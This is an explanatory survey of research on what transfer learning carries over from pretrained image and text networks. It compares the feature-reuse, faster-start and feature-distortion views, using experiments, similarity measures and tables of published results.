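# Feature Reuse and Feature Distortion in Transfer Learning before Large Language Models

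## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the three views of what is transferred

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task and then applying what it learned to another. In pretraining, a developer trains the network on a large general dataset. The developer then adapts it to a narrower target task with less data. For example, a clinic with a few thousand labelled eye photographs can start from a network already trained on more than a million everyday pictures. The method became standard in computer vision during the 2010s and in natural language processing around 2018.

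A feature is a property of the input that a network computes in its hidden layers and that later layers can use, such as an edge in one corner of a picture or the tense of a verb. Between about 2014 and 2022, researchers studied what further training does to the features of a pretrained network, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some found that networks reuse the features on the new task. Others concluded that pretraining mainly saves time, and a third group concluded that the usual way of adapting a network damages what it had learned.

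### Two kinds of pretrained network

Most of the work on images starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 release has 1,281,167 training images, each with one of 1,000 labels (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*). The networks are convolutional. Their early layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond wherever a certain local pattern occurs. Pooling layers in between shrink the picture, so later filters cover larger regions of the original.

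A typical example is VGG16, which Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017) describe layer by layer in *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*. It has 13 convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 512 in the last, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below. The final layer turns 4,096 numbers into 1,000 scores, one per label. In pretraining, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and gradient descent shifts all 138 million weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A typical run repeats this for about a hundred passes over the whole collection.

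The final layer is called the head. Its outputs correspond to the labels of the original task, so a new task normally needs a new head. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) adapted ImageNet networks to diagnose diabetic eye disease by replacing the thousand-class head with a five-class one. On VGG16, a five-class head would have 4,096 × 5 = 20,480 weights, a tiny share of the network's weights.

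BERT, the standard example for text, needs no human labels for pretraining. *BERT* (2018) describes a stack of Transformer layers in which the representation of each token (a word or word fragment) draws on all the other tokens in the passage, both left and right. The smaller version has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 110 million weights; the larger has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and 340 million weights. Google's researchers pretrained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, using two exercises. In the first, they picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover them from context. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did not blank out every picked token because the blank never appears in later use, and the network should not come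 to depend on it. In the second exercise, the network received two passages and had to predict whether the second had followed the first in the original text.

Every input to BERT begins with a special token whose final 768 numbers serve as a summary of the whole text. To adapt BERT to a classification task, a developer puts a linear layer on top of that summary. For a task with three labels this adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, and nothing else in the network is new. (BERT's layers also contain "attention heads", which are internal components and have nothing to do with the head in the sense used here.)

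### What each treatment may change

Both networks fit one short formula, whose notation comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*:

f(x) = v·g(x)

Here x is the input, g(x) is the list of features that reaches the head, and v is the head, a list of weights of the same length. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. With several labels, each label has its own v. In VGG16, g(x) has 4,096 entries, and in the smaller BERT model it has 768. The four common ways of training on a target task differ in the initial parameters of g and in which parameters training can change.

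| Treatment | g at the start | v at the start | What training may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | pretrained | new | v only |
| Partial freezing | pretrained, at least in the frozen layers | new | v and the unfrozen layers of g |
| Full fine-tuning | pretrained | new | v and all of g |
| Training from scratch | random | new | v and all of g |

Linear probing does not change g after pretraining, so its accuracy depends on how well a weighted sum of the pretrained features can solve the new task. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues discuss a similar method, in which the frozen network extracts features for another kind of classifier, such as a support vector machine.

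Partial freezing holds some layers fixed, usually those nearest the input, and trains the rest. Yosinski and colleagues used it to measure how well features transfer. They copied the first n layers of one network into another, initialized the layers above them with random weights, and trained the network with the copied layers either frozen or free to change. They also explain that freezing is useful when the target dataset is small and the copied layers have many weights, because training those layers can then cause overfitting, where the network fits chance details of the training examples. This risk is smaller when there is plenty of target data.

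BERT's designers recommend full fine-tuning, and in most of the research "fine-tuning" alone means full fine-tuning. The new head usually starts from random weights. A variant, LP-FT, first trains the head by linear probing and then runs full fine-tuning from that head, so it differs from the ordinary procedure only in the starting value of v.

Kumar and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning and training from scratch minimize the same loss and differ only in their starting weights. Large networks have many settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. Any lasting benefit of pretraining must therefore come through those starting weights.

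If training doubles one feature and halves its weight in v, the output f(x) stays the same for every input. Features can therefore change without changing what the network does, which complicates every attempt to measure how much fine-tuning has altered them.

### Measuring what changed

To compare a network before and after fine-tuning, researchers run the same n inputs through both versions and record one layer's activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A representation similarity score measures how similar the two tables are as a single number. Three families of scores are common in this literature.

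Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and the score is usually the average of the correlations. Stretching, rotating or reversibly mixing a layer's features doesn't change the score, nor does any other invertible linear transformation. The argument for ignoring such changes is that the next layer could undo them without affecting the output. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any score with this property is the same for all full-rank representations.

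Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares networks without matching their neurons. For each network, one computes how similar a layer's representations are for every pair of n inputs, which gives an n × n table. The score is the correlation between the two networks' tables. If a network represents cats and dogs as similar to each other and different from trucks both before and after fine-tuning, the two versions score as alike, even if different neurons encode those similarities.

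Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of pairwise similarities, with the dot product as the measure of similarity. In the linear version, which Kornblith and colleagues recommend for most purposes, one first subtracts from each column its mean and then computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top of the fraction adds up the squared dot products between every feature in X and every feature in Y. The bottom rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

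A small invented case makes the behaviour visible. Take four photographs and two features: one is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, the other 1 for outdoor scenes and −1 for indoor ones. The rows of X are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose fine-tuning doubles the animal feature, so that the rows of Y are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Then:

- XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with norm √32 ≈ 5.66
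- YᵀY has 16 and 4, with norm √272 ≈ 16.49
- YᵀX has 8 and 4, with squared norm 64 + 16 = 80

CKA is 80 / (5.66 × 16.49), or about 0.86, while CCA is still 1. If fine-tuning had swapped the two features, or doubled both, CKA would also have stayed at 1. If it had wiped out the outdoor feature but kept the animal feature unchanged, CKA would have been 16 / (5.66 × 4), or about 0.71. CKA therefore differs by only 0.15 between a harmless rescaling that the head can cancel and the complete loss of half the features. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, caution more generally that similar representations need not mean similar behaviour, or vice versa. Researchers still use CKA, for instance in *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting under reinforcement learning.

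To find out which information a layer has kept, which similarity scores do not show, researchers train a diagnostic probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the layer's frozen activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a network trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative in tone. A probe on its hidden states might try to predict each word's part of speech, which the network was not trained to do. Comparing the probe's accuracy before and after fine-tuning estimates whether that information became easier or harder to read out. The probe may be linear or somewhat more powerful. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), for instance, uses two-layer networks and averages over five training runs of each. Diagnostic probing works much like linear probing, but its purpose is to measure what information can be read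 from a layer rather than to solve the target task. Belinkov stresses that high probe accuracy does not establish that the network itself uses the information.

### Three views

The reuse view starts from the observation that the first layers of image networks nearly always learn filters for stripes and edges at particular angles and for patches of colour, whatever the dataset or training objective. Yosinski and colleagues call these features general, and call those of the last layer specific because each unit there stands for one label of the original task. On this view, pretraining helps because the target task needs many of the same general features, which fine-tuning can keep and build upon. Its proponents expect less reuse in layers nearer the output and between tasks that are less alike. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, report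 the reuse view as the general belief in the field and accept it in part. They attribute some of the benefit to low-level statistics, meaning the overall distribution of pixel values rather than any visual pattern.

According to the faster-start view, a network with random initial weights can usually reach the same accuracy on the target task if it trains for long enough. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) argue this in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* for object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a picture. They reason that a network without pretraining still has to learn edges and textures, so a comparison on a short training schedule is unfair to it. They grant that pretraining raises accuracy when target data are very scarce, and that it makes research cheaper and quicker. Raghu and colleagues add that some of the speed does not come from the features. They drew random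 weights with the same mean and variance as each pretrained layer, which destroys the features and keeps only the scale of the weights. Training was still faster than from an ordinary random start.

The distortion view concerns inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training examples and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one, such as another collection of small photographs showing the same kinds of object. Kumar and colleagues hold that full fine-tuning changes the features g(x) more for inputs that resemble the training data than for other inputs. They argue that the head adapts to the changed features and then fits the less-changed ones badly. They accept that full fine-tuning usually beats linear probing in-distribution, and they expect damage only when the pretrained features are good and the test inputs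 differ greatly from the fine-tuning data.

All three views can be true of the same network. A clinic might fine-tune an ImageNet network on photographs from its own retinal camera. The edge filters in the lowest layers may barely change. A second network, trained from scratch for several times as long, may match the first on that camera's pictures. On pictures from another clinic's camera, the fine-tuned network may still do worse than a linear probe on the original features. These outcomes are compatible because the three views concern different things. Feature reuse concerns which weights change, which can be seen by comparing g before and after training. The faster-start argument concerns the source of the accuracy gain, and its evidence comes from comparing f from two starting points on familiar data. Distortion concerns performance on unfamiliar inputs, and testing for it means comparing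 how g(x) changes for familiar and unfamiliar x.

Feature reuse and a faster start can describe the same effect, since He and colleagues attribute part of the speedup to low-level features that the pretrained network does not have to relearn. The real disagreement is over amounts, such as how many pretrained layers a distant task can use, or how much target data a randomly initialized network needs to catch up.

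The same questions arise for large language models. On the reweighting account, fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing mechanisms and builds few new ones. The older experiments are relevant because linear probing is the purest case of reweighting, since it changes only the weights on fixed features. Where full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on the same data, some change in g must have contributed. Researchers could also train the networks in these experiments from scratch on the target task to see what they learned from the target data alone, a control that is seldom practical for a large language model.

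## The case that fine-tuned image networks reuse pretrained features

If pretraining helps because its features carry over, layers copied from one network should work on a different task without retraining. To test this, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. The network trained on B classified 62.5% of held-out images correctly.

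They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B, for each n from 1 to 7. If the resulting network does as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers are general, at least for B.

Accuracy could also drop because neighbouring layers learn together, and gradient descent may not find the same solution again when half of the network is frozen. Yosinski and colleagues therefore added a control network whose frozen layers came from the B network. Those layers had already been trained on task B, so any loss in the control must come from splitting the network. They also trained versions of both networks in which the copied layers could change.

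Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly with three frozen layers and more with four to seven. The control network also lost accuracy when cut in the middle, most of all at layers 4 and 5, but lost almost none at layers 6 and 7. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contain co-adapted features, which depend on each other in ways that new upper layers cannot relearn. Lost co-adaptation explains most of the drop in transfer accuracy at layers 3 to 5, which would have looked less general than they are without the control. At layers 6 and 7, most of the drop comes from features that are specific to A's classes.

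When the copied layers were also trained on B, the transferred networks beat the original B network by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% with at least five copied layers. Scarce data cannot explain this gain, since B has hundreds of thousands of pictures. Longer training cannot explain it either, because the transferred networks also beat control networks trained for just as long, by 1.4%. Some benefit of training on A therefore remained after 450,000 further training steps on B.

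The random split favours reuse because it puts similar classes in both halves. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, and each half gets six or seven of them, so a cat detector learned on A is useful on B. Yosinski and colleagues also tried a harder split, between 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural ones. With seven frozen layers, the loss in accuracy grew from 8% to 25%. Features from the distant task still did much better than random filters, since accuracy fell close to chance when three or more layers were random.

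### How well fixed features predict fine-tuning

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 architectures on 12 datasets other than ImageNet, whereas Yosinski and colleagues used one architecture and one collection of pictures. The datasets included food, flowers, textures and aircraft, and their training sets had 2,040 to 75,750 pictures. A network's ImageNet accuracy correlated with its average accuracy on the new datasets at 0.99 under linear probing and 0.96 under full fine-tuning. For the same architectures trained from scratch, the correlation was only 0.55, so most of it depends on the pretrained weights. On the five largest datasets, however, the correlation was 0.86 even from scratch, so a better architecture also helps by itself.

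Full fine-tuning beat linear probing in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, so the pretrained features were good but could usually be improved. But on very small training sets, with 47 to 800 pictures in total, linear probing did as well as fine-tuning or better.

Pretraining improved accuracy more when the ImageNet classes already required the distinctions that the new task needed. On a dataset of 196 car models, the best network reached 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. ImageNet contains more car pictures than that dataset does, 12,455 against 8,144, but they are labeled with only ten broad classes such as "sports car". A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without features that separate one model year from the next. Most of the cat and dog breeds in the pets dataset are ImageNet classes, and pretraining helped far more on that dataset. This is what one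 would expect if the benefit came from particular features. Averaged across datasets, fine-tuning came close to its best accuracy 17 times faster than training from scratch, and it was much faster even on the cars, where accuracy barely improved.

One result complicates the use of linear probing as a measure of feature quality. When Kornblith and colleagues first tried networks that others had published, ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted linear-probing accuracy (a correlation of 0.37, not statistically significant). They traced the problem to four choices in pretraining:

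- label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly softened labels
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- an auxiliary head attached partway up the network
- the lack of a scale parameter in the normalization layers

These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their effect on linear probing was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 architectures, but they had little effect on full fine-tuning. A network whose features perform poorly in linear probing can therefore still be a good starting point for fine-tuning.

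Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, found a similar split within a single pretraining run. They saved a network at many points during pretraining and transferred each saved version to nine datasets. Linear probing usually worked best with a version from partway through. Full fine-tuning favoured later versions, though not always the last. In their smallest experiment, they pretrained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and transferred it to handwritten digits:

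| Length of pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Digits, linear probing | Digits, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs | 70.24% | 96.47% | 99.30% |
| 200 epochs | 95.32% | 88.47% | 99.46% |

An epoch is one pass over the training data. The fine-tuning gap is only 16 of the 10,000 test digits, so the case for later versions rests more on the trend across the larger datasets. The eight-point drop in linear probing is harder to dismiss.

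To explain it, Deng and colleagues divided the last layer's features into a main part, containing the strongest patterns of joint variation, and a weaker remainder. They trained a new head on each part alone. With longer pretraining, accuracy on digits fell from 88% to 59% for the main part and rose from 55% to 71% for the remainder. Fine-tuning then repaired the main part almost completely in both networks. In their view, the strong features become specialized to the original task but are easy to readapt, and the weaker ones that accumulate late in pretraining give fine-tuning its advantage. They did not find the same decline when they pretrained with MoCo-v2, which uses no labels, so the specialization may come from the labels.

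### What two fine-tuned copies have in common

Neyshabur and colleagues studied reuse by comparing trained networks. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four targets that look less and less like ImageNet: photographs, clip art, chest X-rays and quick line drawings by players of an online game. Each training set had 50,000 pictures. They also trained the same architecture from scratch. Pretraining raised accuracy on all four targets and helped most on photographs.

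Neyshabur and colleagues then cut each picture into square blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks preserve parts of objects, while single-pixel blocks preserve only the overall distribution of pixel values. If pretraining helps through visual features, its advantage should shrink as the blocks get smaller. Relative to the accuracy reached, the advantage did shrink on photographs and clip art. It did not shrink on line drawings, so something other than visual features must have contributed there. Fine-tuned networks also learned nearly as fast on shuffled pictures as on intact ones, while networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this to the low-level statistics of the pictures. The scale of the pretrained weights, which Raghu and colleagues tested, may also contribute.

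The shuffling experiment shows that pretrained features matter for accuracy when the target images resemble the pretraining images, but not whether fine-tuning preserves those features. To test that, Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained network separately and looked for signs of their shared starting point.

The first comparison was of the networks' mistakes. On the X-rays, where all the networks were about equally accurate, two fine-tuned copies disagreed in roughly 13,100 diagnoses across five diseases. A fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch disagreed in about 16,800, and two networks trained from scratch in about 16,200. This fits the idea that the two copies rely on the same features. The clip-art results are weaker evidence than they first appear, because a fine-tuned network shared 84% of its mistakes with another fine-tuned copy but 86% with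 a network trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch made many more mistakes, including most of the same ones.

Distances between the networks' weights support the same conclusion as the X-ray results. Two fine-tuned clip-art networks were 178 units apart, while two trained from scratch were 822 apart. Part of the larger distance existed before training, because each network trained from scratch started from its own random weights. Fine-tuning also worked best with smaller learning rates, which keep weights closer to their starting values. On X-rays the gap was modest, with distances of 200 for fine-tuned networks and 255 for those trained from scratch.

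The most persuasive test mixes two trained networks. Given weights Θ₁ and Θ₂, Neyshabur and colleagues evaluated the networks along the straight line between them:

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1

Averaging the weights of two good networks generally produces a bad one, because each network's computation is arranged differently. Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights of pairs of networks in varying proportions. Accuracy collapsed for networks trained from scratch but not for fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network, and some mixtures slightly outperformed both of the copies being mixed. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned copies lie in the same basin, a region of weight settings throughout which the loss stays low.

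Identical initial weights alone do not produce this result. When two networks were trained from scratch with the same initial weights, the barrier between them was slightly lower but still large. Pretraining must therefore have determined much of the solution before fine-tuning began. Even copies fine-tuned on different targets, such as photographs and clip art, could be mixed in this way, and the mixtures performed better than the copies themselves. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning refines an existing solution, although it does not show which features survive.

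### Reuse by layer

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared features directly using CKA, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical representations. A ResNet-50 has a first convolution followed by four stages of layers.

| Networks compared | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: fine-tuned and pretrained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
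| X-rays: two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| X-rays: fine-tuned and from scratch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| X-rays: two from scratch | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Clip art: fine-tuned and pretrained | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Neyshabur and colleagues describe the fine-tuned and pretrained networks as highly similar, which is fair only by comparison with the networks trained from scratch. On X-rays, similarity to the pretrained network is only 0.62 out of 1 at the first convolution and falls to 0.05 at the last stage, so "reuse" describes the lower layers much better than the upper ones. At every depth, the two fine-tuned copies also resemble each other more than one of them resembles the original. They seem to have changed in partly the same way, which their shared starting point would encourage.

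The clip-art row is an exception to this decline, because similarity recovers to 0.50 at the last stage. Clip art shows everyday objects, as ImageNet does, so the upper layers may have needed to change less. But the similarity between two networks fine-tuned on clip art was only 0.12 at that stage, which makes the 0.50 hard to interpret.

Neyshabur and colleagues found a similar ordering with a test that does not depend on CKA. They moved one part of a fine-tuned network back towards its pretrained weights, added random noise and measured the damage. Parts nearer the output were more sensitive to these changes, although the first convolution was sensitive too. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022), another study using CKA, also reports that early layers do not change.

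Pictures of individual features help explain what happens in the layers between the stable bottom and the altered top. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet network on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with no layers frozen. Before and after fine-tuning, they used gradient ascent to generate an image for each channel (the output of one filter) that makes it respond as strongly as possible. In the lowest layers, the patterns stayed the same and usually only their colours shifted. In the middle layers, some detectors for parts of animal faces became detectors for parts of human faces.

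Whether that counts as reuse depends partly on the definition. The detector developed directly from the pretrained one, but it responds to something new. Szabó and colleagues also observed that in higher layers the images from before and after fine-tuning rarely looked alike, and that face features appeared after training on as few as 100 to 600 pictures. They take this to suggest that the network acquired many of these features during fine-tuning. They caution that people readily see patterns in ambiguous images, and their study has no numerical test.

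In *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained convolutional network to recognize artistic styles in paintings. For each channel, they compared the 100 training pictures that activated it most before and after fine-tuning. A channel that detected arches kept 46 of its top 100, while two random sets of 100 from about 70,000 pictures would usually share none. Other channels changed more, including one that went from detecting a flower-like shape to detecting the pediment of a house.

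Gonthier and colleagues report two findings that limit how much the pretrained middle layers can explain. When they repeated fine-tuning with the same settings, the same channel sometimes became a very different detector, responding to houses in one run and flowers in another. When they kept only the low-level ImageNet layers and started the rest from random weights, the network still learned clear middle-layer detectors, for example for drapery, so good lower layers and enough target data were sufficient to learn them.

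In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) later looked for reuse among more finely separated concepts in CLIP, a network pretrained on images together with text. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few entries from a list of 49,152 learned concepts. Most of the accuracy gained in adaptation came from linking concepts that CLIP already had to the new classes. But the adaptation method trained only a few added input tokens and left every pretrained weight frozen. This allowed little opportunity to build new features, so the result is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning.

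### How far the weights themselves move

Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet networks of the 2010s. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned newer Transformers and measured reuse in the weights. They compared Earth-observation models, pretrained mainly on satellite data, with CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were pretrained on natural images.

Their main score uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part has an input direction that it responds to, an output direction that it produces and a singular value that sets its strength. Let U and V hold the output and input directions of the 32 strongest parts before fine-tuning, and U′ and V′ those afterwards. The spectral stability index is

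SSI = (‖UᵀU′‖² + ‖VᵀV′‖²) / 64

The index equals 1 if the strongest directions span the same space as before and 0 if the two spaces have nothing in common. Changing only the strength of these directions leaves the index at 1, as long as they remain the strongest. Turkoglu and colleagues also measured the size of the weight change relative to the original weights, and the change's effective rank, which is roughly the share of available directions over which the change is spread.

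| Average after full fine-tuning (attention layers / feed-forward layers) | Earth-observation models | CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral stability index | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Relative size of change | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Effective rank of change | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.25 |

Fine-tuning changed the natural-image networks very little, but it changed much of the leading structure of the Earth-observation models. The size of the changes does not fully explain this difference. On a crop-classification task, random changes of the same size would have left the index at about 0.7, but fine-tuning brought it below 0.4. Across five Earth-observation models on one task, the index also had a correlation of 0.92 with CKA, a measure of feature similarity.

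A network can have a high index simply because it has not trained enough. Turkoglu and colleagues checked this by varying the learning rate for three of the networks. DINOv3's index stayed above 0.99 at the settings where it performed best, but Presto, an Earth-observation model, became steadily more accurate as its index fell.

They also tried a method that keeps every direction fixed and trains only the singular values, which is close to pure reweighting inside the network. On natural images it often matched full fine-tuning. With DINOv3, it scored 81.4 on an object-outlining task, compared with 77.5 for full fine-tuning. But on the crop-classification task, the Earth-observation models averaged 65.9% with this method and 83.9% with full fine-tuning, so reweighting the existing directions was far from enough.

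The two groups of networks had mostly been fine-tuned on different tasks, and mapping crops may require more change than recognizing pets. Turkoglu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both groups on the same two overhead-image tasks, with the same colour channels and the same kind of head. DINOv3's index was 0.97 on one task and 0.76 on the other, higher than any Earth-observation model's. It also outperformed the best of those models by 9.6 and 7.0 points. Its predecessor DINOv2, also pretrained on natural images, kept less of its structure than any Earth-observation model, with indices of 0.61 and 0.12. Pretraining on natural images therefore does not guarantee reuse.

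## The case that pretraining mainly gives a faster start

A fine-tuned network can keep its pretrained features even when they aren't necessary for its performance. On the faster-start view, a network trained from scratch does just as well if it is trained for long enough. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this on object detection.

### Training from scratch on COCO

They used Mask R-CNN, a standard system that draws a box around each object in a picture, names it and marks its pixels. It extracts features with a ResNet, which developers usually pretrain on ImageNet. They trained the system on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with about 118,000 training pictures and about seven labelled objects in each. The main score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, names them correctly and places the boxes accurately.

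Kaiming He and colleagues made only two changes to the usual recipe. The first was to use normalization methods that work with small batches, in both pretrained and randomly initialized networks. Batch normalization layers rescale each feature by its mean and variance over the pictures in the current batch. Detectors need large pictures, so only two fit on each processor, and statistics from two pictures are unreliable. A pretrained network can use its ImageNet statistics instead, but a randomly initialized one has none. He and colleagues thought researchers who overlooked this problem could easily conclude that detectors are hard to train from scratch.

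The second change was longer training. A "2×" schedule has 180,000 steps and a "6×" schedule has 540,000. All other settings stayed at values that earlier researchers had chosen for pretrained networks.

| Schedule | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 3× | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
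| 4× | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 5× | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 6× | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

On the 2× schedule, the pretrained ResNet-50 leads by 3.5 points, and researchers who stopped there would have attributed the whole lead to pretraining. By 6×, the lead is gone. The pretrained network gains only 0.8 points from the extra steps because it was already close to its best accuracy at the start of the table.

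The schedule from scratch is three times as long, but the pretrained network has already been through ImageNet about a hundred times. COCO pictures are much larger than ImageNet's, so He and colleagues also compared the number of pixels processed. By their figures, pretraining plus a 2× schedule comes to about 9.5 trillion pixels, and a 6× schedule from scratch comes to about 9.1 trillion. Training from scratch therefore processes no more pixels in total, but a developer who can download the pretrained network for free would have to do three times as much training without it.

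Training from scratch matched or slightly beat pretraining where exact position mattered. When the score counted only boxes that fitted closely, training from scratch was ahead by 1.0 point with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ResNet-101. In locating people's joints, it drew level (65.6 against 65.5) without extra training steps. ImageNet labels name the object in a picture but don't give its position, so He and colleagues did not expect pretraining to help much with these tasks. Yosinski and colleagues may have found a lasting benefit because they transferred between two halves of ImageNet, which have the same kind of labels.

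### How much target data it takes to catch up

He and colleagues then reduced the amount of COCO data. For each amount, they searched for the best settings for the pretrained network and used the same settings for the network trained from scratch, which favours pretraining.

| COCO training pictures | Pretrained (AP) | From scratch (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
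| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 pictures, the network without pretraining needed 220,000 steps to match what the pretrained one reached in 60,000. With 1,000 pictures it never caught up, and a separate search for better settings raised its score only to 5.4. Its loss on the training pictures fell as low as the pretrained network's, so the cause was poor generalization to new pictures rather than slow optimization. With this little data, more steps on the same pictures could not replace pretraining.

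The number of pictures is only a rough guide to where that range begins. PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, has 15,000 training pictures, yet the pretrained network scored 82.7 after 18,000 steps and the one trained from scratch only 77.6 after 144,000. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that VOC has too few objects per picture, 2.3 on average, and too few categories, 20 against COCO's 80. A rough count supports them. VOC's 35,000 or so labelled objects lie between the roughly 25,000 in 3,500 COCO pictures, where training from scratch fell behind, and the 70,000 in 10,000 pictures, where it kept up.

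### Better pretraining on the same benchmark

He, Girshick and Dollár later returned to COCO with three colleagues in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xie et al., 2021). They replaced the ResNet with a vision Transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens. They compared a random start with four kinds of ImageNet pretraining, only one of which used the labels. Of the others, MoCo v3 learned by contrasting pictures with each other, while BEiT and MAE hid parts of each picture and trained the network to fill them in, as BERT does with words.

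| Starting weights | Smaller Transformer (AP) | Larger Transformer (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet with labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| BEiT | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| MAE | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Pretraining with labels again did not improve final accuracy, and here it did slightly worse than a random start. But the two masking methods beat the random start, by up to 2.6 points in the larger network. Training the randomly started networks for longer would probably not have closed the gap. They already had up to 400 passes over COCO, compared with at most 100 for the pretrained networks, and most networks showed signs of overfitting on the longest schedules.

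BEiT relies on a component trained on about 250 million other pictures, so MAE is the cleaner comparison. MAE used the same ImageNet pictures as pretraining with labels, though it went through them 1,600 times rather than 200 or 300. The 2018 conclusion therefore holds for the kind of pretraining that He and colleagues tested, but not for every kind. All four methods still made training on COCO about four times faster.

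### Robustness at equal accuracy

Pretraining can also make a difference that AP and ordinary accuracy don't show. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted that training from scratch catches up on such measures and looked at others. They used the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and pretrained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size.

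One test used adversarial examples, which are pictures with small pixel changes that an attacker chooses to cause mistakes. The standard defence is to train on these pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way from scratch classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of attacked ones correctly. A network with adversarial pretraining on ImageNet and only five passes over CIFAR-10 classified 87.1% and 57.4% correctly. Longer training could hardly have helped the first network, because networks like it already classify every attacked training picture correctly.

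Much of this robustness seems to come from the features. When Hendrycks and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only the final layer, it reached 46.6% accuracy on attacked pictures, slightly more than a network with all its layers trained from scratch. But the benefit depends on using attacked pictures in pretraining as well, since ordinary pretraining gave no substantial robustness.

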